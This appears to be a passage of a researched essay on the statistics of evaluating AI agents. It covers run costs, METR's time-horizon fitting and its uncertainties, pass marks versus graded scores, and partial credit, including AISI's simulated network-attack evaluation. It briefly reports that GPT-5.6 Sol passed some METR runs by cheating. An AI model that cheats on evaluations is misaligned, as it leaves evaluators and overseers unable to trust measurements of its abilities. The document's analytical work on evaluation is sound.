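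The formula also leaves out costs paid once per task. To include them, the evaluator can divide them by the total number of runs the task will get and add the result to C. Suppose a long task costs $20,000 to build and baseline, and each agent attempts it six times. If 50 agents attempt it before it becomes too easy, the one-time cost adds $67 to each run. If only ten do, it adds $333, and the cost of a unit of information from the long task in the table rises from about $10,500 to about $17,500. Fast progress in AI therefore makes evaluation more expensive even when the price of a run stays the same.

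### What cheaper tokens change

A fall in token prices reduces only the part of C spent on tokens. Suppose the $500 run consists of $400 for tokens, $60 for machines and $40 for checking. If tokens become 90% cheaper, the run costs $140, and the cost per unit of information falls from about $10,500 to about $2,900. Including the $333 share of building and baselining, the full cost of a run falls by 43%, from $833 to $473. Further price cuts would save very little, since tokens would account for only $40 of the $473.

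The evaluator would still need 85 runs, because the price of tokens doesn't affect how much information a pass or fail provides. It also doesn't affect specialists' wages or the weeks they need for a long task. Cheaper tokens might indirectly reduce the amount of specialist work needed if language models could estimate how long a task would take a person, which METR staff name as an active area of research. But someone would have to check those estimates against real human times, and there are hardly any for the longest tasks.

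Lower token prices may not reduce the total bill, because people also use more tokens, and agents generally need more of them for longer tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October, and that spending at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000. This was ordinary research work, so the figures don't directly measure the cost of evaluations. But an evaluator who wants to know what agents can do when people use them this way has to allow similar budgets in tests.

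Spending the savings on a larger budget for each run can make sense if it raises the success rate. Going from 5% to 10% increases the information in a run from 0.0475 to 0.09, so it would be worth paying up to about 1.9 times as much per run. However, the evaluator would then be measuring a different quantity, the agent's success rate with a larger budget. The extra spending may also fail to help. When Kapoor and colleagues compared settings that made models reason for longer or shorter, the longer setting reduced accuracy in most cases.

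## Turning passes and fails into a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known capability figure calculated from pass/fail runs. Kwa, West and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is estimated to have a 50% chance of passing. The calculation ignores how long the agent itself takes, which might be ten minutes for a four-hour task.

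### From runs to a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks, each labeled with the time a human needs to complete it. Time Horizon 1.1, the version released in January 2026, has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones from a set called SWAA, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are much more common among long tasks, and only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

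The agent usually attempts each task six to eight times, and a script checks whether each run passed. Some tasks produce a numerical score rather than a pass or fail. In the RE-Bench tasks, for example, the agent has to improve a program or a model as much as it can. For these tasks, the evaluator has to choose a threshold score that counts as a pass.

A threshold can hide how much an agent has improved. If the threshold is 0.80, an agent that scores 0.79 in every run has a success rate of zero, and a successor that always scores 0.81 has a success rate of 100%. In METR's results, the success rate on a RE-Bench task about training a small chat model rose from zero with Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% with Claude Opus 4.6. The pass/fail record would look the same whether the newer model was slightly better or far better. METR's continuous time horizon is an attempt to use the scores themselves.

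Next, METR weights the tasks. The suite groups similar tasks into families of one to 20. If every task counted equally, a family of 16 would count 16 times as much as a single unrelated task, even though the 16 tasks overlap. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

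METR then fits a curve to each agent's success rates:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the logistic formula from educational testing, with the logarithm of h as the agent's ability, the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty and β as the slope. The odds of passing are therefore (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the length of the task halves the odds of passing.

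A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the agent's results most probable, taking the weights into account. Setting P(pass) to any success rate p and solving for t gives the agent's horizon at that rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the data at three levels. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as it started with. It then draws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. After each round of resampling, METR recomputes the weights and fits the curve again. The middle 95% of the fitted horizons from many rounds forms the interval. Because whole families can drop out or appear more than once, the interval reflects the choice of tasks as well as luck within runs.

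### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's results for that model on the original suite of 170 tasks. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

The formula then gives a horizon for any other success rate.

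| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |

With a slope of 0.58, the agent's success rate falls from 80% to 50% only when tasks become almost eleven times as long. Such a shallow slope makes the horizon hard to locate, because the information in a run depends on the square of the slope. Suppose an evaluator already knew the slope and wanted a 95% interval from half to twice the true horizon. That would take about 32 independent runs on tasks the agent passes half the time if the slope were 1, and about 94 if it were 0.58.

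Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the suite still has plenty of room to measure leading models at 80% or 95%. He is right that the suite has many more tasks at the relevant lengths. But the horizons at the top of the table come mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. Nobody has shown, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5 fails one seven-second task in a hundred. An evaluator would need about 300 passes in a row, from many different tasks, to show that the failure rate on such tasks was below 1%.

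### Where the tasks run out

METR can locate an agent's horizon only if the agent passes some easier tasks and fails some harder ones, which Lee (2026) describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* as bracketing the agent. The brackets have become much wider for the strongest agents.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
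| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |

The first five rows are METR's January figures for Time Horizon 1.1, and the last is from Lee. Adding tasks had already brought the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 closer to the estimate. On the original suite, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, the interval for its time horizon ran from 1.8 to 21 hours, with the upper limit at 4.4 times the estimate. With 31 such tasks, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate.

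The larger suite helped less with Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve some of the hardest tasks in it. Without enough failures on the longest tasks, many different horizons fit the results about equally well. David Rein of METR stressed at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

Claude Mythos Preview, a still stronger model, had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more and none lasts more than 30, so the upper limit depends heavily on a handful of tasks. In a simplified bootstrap that redraws 228 tasks at random, ignoring families, those five tasks make up two or fewer of the draws about one time in eight. The refitted curve then has almost no data to constrain it at the long end. Because the bootstrap only redraws tasks that are in the suite, Mythos Preview's proportionally narrower interval than that of Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't necessarily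 mean that METR had better evidence about 50-hour tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem because some of its runs passed by cheating. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours with those runs counted as fails, more than 270 hours with them counted as passes, and 71 hours under a third way of counting them. The two higher figures are also far beyond the longest task, so they are extrapolations that depend on the curve keeping its shape.

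Relabelling a few runs can change the estimated horizon substantially. Suppose an agent attempts five 16-hour tasks six times each and passes 15 of the 30 runs. Its 50% horizon, judged from these tasks alone, is 16 hours. If a reviewer changes nine of the fails to passes, its success rate rises to 80%, and with a slope of 0.58 the horizon becomes about 171 hours. METR's fit also uses shorter tasks, but if the agent passes nearly all of them, those runs give little evidence about where its success rate falls to 50%.

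### How much the statistics matter

In a March 2026 review of its statistical choices, METR reported a mistake in its fitting software, which included a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too shallow. The slope of 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore probably a little too low. For a strong agent, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, so a shallower curve through the same results falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

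Failures on easy tasks can distort the curve in the same direction. A steep logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost certainly pass a one-minute task. If the agent fails one, perhaps through a careless slip, fitting that failure makes the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Claude Opus 4.6. This made the record strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

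METR tried other curves that are less sensitive to such failures. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. To compare how well the curves predicted unseen results, METR left out one family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the agent's success on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each agent apparently added more noise than it removed.

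The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Much of the difference came from RE-Bench. METR thinks the model's high scores there are legitimate, not a sign that it had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and the model is also good at other optimisation tasks. Even so, a few tasks that happened to suit one model changed its horizon by 40%. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

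The human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose times are too long, just as the top scorers on a noisy exam include many who were lucky. This probably inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. METR tried to measure the effect by adding noise to the task lengths, tracking how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggested that correcting for the noise might lower leading 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

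By contrast, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its task lengths, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the intervals by 14%. The post is an independent analysis with code written almost entirely by AI, so its exact figures need checking.

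In every version of that analysis, the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10%. A growth rate can be right even when the individual horizons are wrong. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between last year's horizon and this year's stays the same. An error that affects hard tasks more than easy ones can change that ratio. For example, METR may have used more skilled people on its harder tasks, which could change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility but didn't have the data to test it.

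Changing the tasks can also change the estimated growth rate. When METR moved from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions it retested fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

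### Is a longer task always harder?

METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so going from three minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using 26 AIs' results on METR's 228 tasks.

They started from the version of METR's curve with a common slope, then replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces. The spline could bend to fit the data, as long as difficulty never fell as tasks got longer. It had the same shape for all 26 AIs, so the fit of each part used data from every AI.

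Their second method is an item response model in which every task has its own difficulty. A task's length predicts its difficulty, but a task or its whole family can be harder or easier than length suggests. The method also gives repeated runs less weight, because they tend to agree. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and followed METR's common-slope curve.

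The fitted spline is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On these tasks, a typical half-hour job is hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical two-minute one, so a small improvement in ability can move an agent's horizon across most of that range. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement, although both steps multiply the horizon by about the same amount. Horizons in the flat region are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small error in estimated ability produces a large error in the horizon.

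To test the new methods on data they had not been fitted to, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, predicted each group from a fit to the other four, and scored the predictions in twelve ways. Both methods had better average scores than METR's common-slope curve on all twelve. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. For most individual AIs, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

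For the strongest AIs, all three methods gave nearly the same curve, so better statistics improved the time horizon estimates for earlier AIs more than those for the latest ones. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their second method, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's figures therefore seem to be good measures of relative ability on this suite, even where they are poor measures of task length.

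None of these methods can show what happens beyond the longest task. The next flat region might begin at two days, and then a modest improvement in ability would make horizons rise sharply. Difficulty might instead rise more steeply with task length, and then horizons would appear to stall while agents kept improving. The existing results fit either possibility, and only runs on longer tasks can distinguish them.

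### What new tasks can add

In early 2026, a METR staff member wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create similar software tasks hard enough to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. Agents had already written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months.

METR published an update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as more open-ended and far longer than the original ones. The task lengths are estimates, and if they are no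 more accurate than METR's earlier estimates, one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four. The longer tasks can extend the curve, but the hours marked along it will be less certain.

METR's new doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is between the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the period since 2023 and the 89 days it gave for the period since 2024. At this rate, if a suite's longest tasks are four times the leading agent's horizon, the horizon would reach them in a little over seven months. The measurements would get worse before then, because METR needs a good number of tasks that the agent fails.

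The update also includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at these kinds of tasks than at coding. No script can pass or fail an evaluation design, so a researcher has to spend time scoring each run. METR has also tried measures without a pass mark, such as the expenditure horizon, which The Decoder describes as the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement.

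An older complaint is that the suite contains too little realistic work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the people it timed are a small, biased sample. METR's original paper acknowledged many of the ways its tasks differ from real work, including loose limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence intervals but would not answer this objection.

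Companies' records of their own work offer a rough comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we place the two groups at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a slope of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March, when the rates were 23% and 13%, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes.

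Each of these horizons is based on only two points, and OpenAI estimated both the human times and the success rates. Still, 2.2 hours is well below METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. The gap is good evidence that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do 12 hours of a researcher's work. METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, because an agent can have a long horizon on self-contained tasks and a short one on research inside a company.

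## Scores that record how well or how far

Many tasks produce a number before an evaluator converts it to a pass or a fail. For example, a program runs 20% faster, a trained model reaches 85% accuracy, or an agent completes 16 of 32 steps. Evaluators who keep the number usually learn more from the same run.

### What a pass mark costs

Suppose an agent's scores on a task are normally distributed with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ. An evaluator who keeps the scores gets Fisher information of 1/σ² about μ from each run.

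Now suppose the evaluator records only whether each score reached a pass mark c. Write z = (c − μ)/σ for the distance from the mean to the pass mark, in standard deviations. The success rate is

p = 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If μ rises slightly, p rises at the rate φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The information in a pass or fail is the square of that rate divided by the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p). Dividing by the 1/σ² that the full score would have given leaves

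share of information kept = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

With the pass mark exactly at the mean, φ(z) is 1/√(2π) and p is 1/2, so the share is 2/π, or about 64%.

| Position of the pass mark | Success rate | Information kept | Pass/fail runs needed to match 100 scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 13% | 763 |
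| 3 standard deviations above | 0.13% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

The losses are the same for pass marks at the same distance below the mean. They grow with distance because the success rate hardly changes with the agent's ability when the pass mark is far from the mean. If an agent's mean score improves by half a standard deviation, its success rate rises from 50% to 69% if the pass mark was at the old mean, but only from 0.13% to 0.62% if it was three standard deviations above.

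*Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) derives this formula for devices such as sensors that can send only one bit per measurement. Moving the pass mark as results come in can't beat the 64%. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2017) proves that any one-bit method needs at least π/2, or about 1.57, times as many normally distributed measurements as a method that uses the full values, even if each bit depends on all the earlier ones. The 2019 paper shows that adjusting the mark once is enough to reach that limit in a large sample. An evaluator who can only get passes and fails could therefore use a first batch of runs to find a mark that the agent reaches about half the time, and use that mark for the rest.

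The derivation assumes that the evaluator knows the spread of the scores. An agent that averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and one that averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05 both reach a mark of 0.80 in 16% of runs. Pass/fail results could not distinguish the two agents, however many runs the evaluator did, but a few dozen scores probably would.

A pass mark also distorts comparisons between tests of different difficulty. Psychologists often score memory tests as success or failure, and *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging* explains that this shrinks the apparent difference between two groups by an amount that depends on the test's difficulty. The shrinkage factor is the square root of the share in the table. A small gap between two agents, measured in standard deviations, would keep about 80% of its size on a test they pass half the time and 36%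 on one they pass 2.3% of the time. The same two agents would therefore appear less than half as far apart on the harder test.

Sometimes the evaluator still needs a pass rate, perhaps because a safety policy sets a limit on it. Medical researchers similarly report the proportion of babies born under 2,500 grams. *Dichotomisation using a distributional approach when the outcome is skewed* describes a method that calculates such a proportion from the mean and standard deviation of the full measurements. If an agent's 20 scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the method gives a 16% chance of reaching 0.80, with a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. Counting passes among the 20 runs would give a standard error of about 8.2 points.

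This method depends on the shape of the distribution, and agents' scores often don't follow a bell curve. Nearly a third of the runs by Li and colleagues scored close to zero. The amount of information lost by using a pass mark also depends on the shape. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. By the formula, a pass mark at its centre loses no information about the centre, while one two standard deviations away keeps only 3%. The 64% figure therefore applies only to scores that follow a bell curve, but a distant pass mark loses a lot of information under both distributions.

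### Reading a score as human time

In a note comparing measures of capability, METR describes a "continuous time horizon" that keeps the score and still gives an answer in hours.

The method needs a human curve, s_H, which gives the score a person would reach after each amount of time. The agent works with a fixed budget x and reaches a score s_A(x). The evaluator finds that score on the human curve and reads off the time:

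continuous time horizon = s_H⁻¹(s_A(x))

Suppose people average 0.40 after four hours on a task and 0.60 after eight. If the pass mark is the eight-hour average of 0.60, an agent that scores 0.50 and an agent that scores 0.10 both fail. But people take about 5.7 hours to reach the first agent's score and well under four to reach the second's.

METR calls this method "much more statistically efficient" than the binary one but doesn't give a figure for the gain, which will depend on where the pass mark would have been and on the slope of the human curve. In the invented example, a score of 0.50 ± 0.05 corresponds to a range of 4.8 to 6.7 hours. A score of 0.72 ± 0.05 corresponds to a range that starts at 13 hours and runs past the end of the curve, because people in this example improve slowly after the first day.

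METR gives two reasons why an evaluator might still prefer pass/fail scoring. The first is that a single point on the human curve is easier to measure than the whole curve. An evaluator can pay people to work for eight hours and use their scores as the pass mark.

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was an early attempt to measure more of the curve of progress against time or spending. In most of its seven problems, the agent can call a scoring function as it works, which helps an evaluator plot this curve for both people and agents. Agents tended to lead people at first and fall behind when both had longer to work.

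Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) measured how people's scores changed with hours worked on harder tasks. Their benchmark, *PaperBench*, asks an agent to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, without seeing the original code. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of its papers, with three attempts per paper. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, only the best attempt on each paper continued. The researchers graded saved copies of the work from different points in each attempt.

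OpenAI's o1 scored higher than the people at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours of work. Its continuous time horizon on these papers was therefore about a day. But the human curve came from the best of three attempts, so a typical participant would have needed longer to match o1. Participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the curve doesn't show what people can do unaided.

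Public contests give evaluators free human scores, but the hours behind them may be unknown. In a July post, METR (2026) estimated a human curve for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements, which together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and the discussion around it. For those six improvements, the model's total was 37% lower than the contributors' figure. METR scaled the model's estimates up to match and arrived at about 16 hours of human work per 1% improvement.

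METR used this curve to compare costs in dollars, but it also gives a rough time horizon. After METR's checks, Claude Opus 4.8 had found a speed-up of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%, which correspond to horizons of 24 and 16 hours. With a pass mark of 2%, both would have failed, as would two older models that found nothing. METR's confidence interval for the scaling correction alone would put Opus 4.8's horizon anywhere from 16 to 40 hours. The contest's maintainer also thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's would be good enough to accept. Counting only those parts lowers the horizons to about 14 and 8 hours.

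METR's second reason for using pass/fail scoring is that human progress may come in steps. If people score 0.40 until their tenth hour and then jump to 0.70, every agent score between those two corresponds to the same ten hours, so the extra detail in the score adds nothing. The speedrun contributors described something similar. Most of their time went into ideas that failed, and one estimated about 20 hours of tinkering before a single record began to work. Averaged over dozens of records, though, the hours needed per 1% improvement were fairly steady. A continuous time horizon is therefore likely to work better with a curve averaged over many people or improvements than with one person's record.

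### Credit for part of a task

Some tasks end in a single success or failure but have intermediate steps that a script can check, so an evaluator can count how many steps a model completes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, averaged 22 steps and was the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10.

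Until those first completions, a pass/fail record would have shown zero for every model. Even with them, completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good, a split as uneven as 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 would occur by chance about one time in five. The step counts can give somewhat stronger evidence. If they varied about as much for both models, and as little as Mythos Preview's average allows, the six-step gap is about two standard errors.

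The average also doesn't show how much the runs differed. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview finished in ten attempts. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. An evaluator could publish all ten counts with the mean, since the list is short.

Not every task has a fixed order of steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a computer desktop, has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It checks all of them against the final state of the computer, so that an agent can do the work in any sensible order. Li and colleagues also check the final state. They give each part k of a task a score r_k between 0 and 1 and a weight w_k, and combine them as

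R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

A part may be a yes-or-no check, a measurement such as how closely the agent reproduced a figure, or the share of repeated games it won.

PaperBench's checklists are much more detailed. Starace and colleagues arranged the requirements for each paper as a tree. The requirement at the root might be that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This is split into the separate contributions, and those into narrower requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. These smallest requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers, are pass/fail. Every other requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the root's score is the agent's overall score for that paper.

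Each of the smallest requirements concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Matching results would be enough to prove a replication, but few agents got that far. Giving credit for code and execution therefore separates agents that a stricter score would treat alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0%, o1 13.2% and DeepSeek-R1 6.0%. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. If only full replication had counted as a pass, nearly all attempts by both people and agents would have failed.

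Scoring in this much detail is expensive. An expert spent several full days writing each checklist with one of the paper's original authors. A human grader needed tens of hours per attempt, so the researchers used a language model as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. The run cost about $400 with o1, so grading added about 17%. If scores follow a bell curve, a full score gives 57% more information than a pass/fail result with an ideally placed pass mark. That would justify the grading cost even if the pass/fail test were free, but not necessarily the cost of writing the checklist.

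### How much the extra detail is worth

Counting each milestone as a separate test is sound only if the milestones are independent. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small number, but reply that their benchmark evaluates agents on thousands of individual requirements. However, an agent that misunderstands a paper's method will probably fail many of those requirements together.

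AISI's results show that steps can be far from independent. If Mythos Preview had passed each of the 32 steps independently with probability 22/32, it would have completed the whole attack about once in 160,000 runs, but it did so in three of its ten runs. A count of completed steps has only 33 possible values, from 0 to 32, so it carries at most log₂ 33 bits, or about 5 bits.

Statisticians convert correlated results into an equivalent number of independent ones. For n steps with an average correlation of ρ between pairs of steps in the same run, the formula is

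effective number of steps = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the steps are uncorrelated, 32 of them count as 32 independent observations. With a correlation of 0.2 between steps, they count as 4.4, and with perfect correlation they count as one.

AISI didn't publish the correlation between steps, but its summary figures imply a minimum. If the steps were independent, with an average success rate of 22/32, the number completed per run would have a variance of at most 6.9. Three runs completed all 32 steps and the other seven averaged 18, which gives a variance of at least 43, about six times as large. By that measure, the 32 steps gave no more information than about five independent ones would. The estimate comes from only ten runs, so the true number could be rather different, but it is unlikely to be close to 32.

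Adding more milestones soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between milestones. In PaperBench, each paper has about 416 requirements at the finest level. If their average correlation were only 0.1, they would give about as much information as ten independent ones, and the 8,316 requirements across all 20 papers would give about as much as 200.

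Correlation between steps doesn't make the score itself wrong, and the evaluator can easily correct the error bars by calculating one score per run and measuring how much those scores vary between runs, instead of treating steps as separate observations. However, a run that stops at step 4 gives no evidence about step 20, and no formula can supply it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes starting some runs from saved checkpoints where the earlier stages are already complete, which would give direct evidence about the later ones.

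#### Weights and what they reward

A combined score depends on weights that someone has to choose, and different weights can rank the same work differently. Suppose a checklist has two parts, code and results. Agent A scores 75% on code and 25% on results, while agent B scores 40% and 50%. B wins by 46% to 45% if results count for three-fifths of the total, but A wins by 55% to 44% if code counts for three-fifths.

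PaperBench weights each requirement by its importance to the paper, not its difficulty. This makes the score more meaningful to someone who wants the replication, but easy requirements with large weights can raise every agent's score without distinguishing between agents. PaperBench also weights every paper equally, although the checklists range from 94 to 2,551 items, including the headings above the smallest requirements. A typical item on the shortest list therefore affects the final average far more than one on the longest.

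Evaluators have to choose weights, since even a pass/fail result for the whole task is a choice to give credit only when every part is complete. But they can fix the weights before seeing any results, publish the scores for each part, and recalculate the ranking under other reasonable weights. If A beats B under all of them, the choice hardly matters. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report where each does better, for example that A is better at code and B at results. The evaluator also needs a rule for items where the saved record doesn't contain enough evidence. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) allows the judge to abstain on these.

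#### Progress and completion

A high partial score would be most useful if it predicted which agents were about to succeed. Across the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between average score and pass rate was 0.74. That is fairly strong, but part of it is automatic, because every pass scores at least 0.95 and so raises the average. The correlation between partial progress and passes on other tasks may well be lower.

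PaperBench offers a more direct test because it has a cheaper version that grades only the code. For o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so the code score explained about 23% of the variation in the full score. Writing plausible code for an experiment is evidently quite different from getting the experiment to work. The researchers estimate that the code-only version costs about $210 per paper, including grading, compared with $466 for the full one. The cheaper version is poor value for evaluators who want to predict full replication, though it may be good value for those interested only in coding.

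Partial scores can be useful even if they don't predict completion. They can show that one agent gets further than another, which may matter if a person could finish the job. They can also correct a false explanation of a failure. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's second simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial systems.

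To claim that a model can complete a task, an evaluator still needs runs in which it does. Li and colleagues found 90 runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95, compared with 50 that passed, and they expect such near misses to be an early sign of progress. To test that, evaluators would have to check whether the models with the most near misses on a task, or their successors, are the first to pass it.

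#### Noise in the scores

Luck affects graded scores too. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks that required finding and operating a specialist model, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. They tested 432 agent configurations on each task and ran each configuration five times. The configurations differed in model size, time limit, the information provided and two other settings. On the three tasks they pooled, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for the rest.

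The 54% covers only runs that made a genuine attempt, defined as beating a trivial answer by a set margin. Including the other completed runs raises it to about 61%. The figure also depends on which configurations the researchers compared, so it doesn't apply to graded scores in general. Noise would have made up almost all of the variance if the configurations had been nearly identical, and much less if they had ranged from a very weak model to a very strong one.

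Pass/fail results from the same runs would contain the same luck, and reducing scores to pass or fail would normally discard information as well. Averaging over several runs helps with both scores and pass/fail results. Real differences account for 46% of the variance in single scores, and would account for about 81% of the variance in five-run averages. If the scores followed a bell curve, an evaluator using a pass mark would need about eight runs to do as well, and more if the mark was far from the mean.

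Graded scores can still do worse than a pass mark when a few runs go badly wrong, because a handful of very low scores can dominate the average. A pass mark limits their effect by counting every fail the same. On the galaxy task, more than half of the completed runs failed to beat the trivial answer by the margin, and some scored far below it. Even with five runs, the 95% interval for a configuration's average was about ±92% of the gap between the trivial answer's score and the specialist model's, compared with about ±13% on the DNA and RNA tasks.

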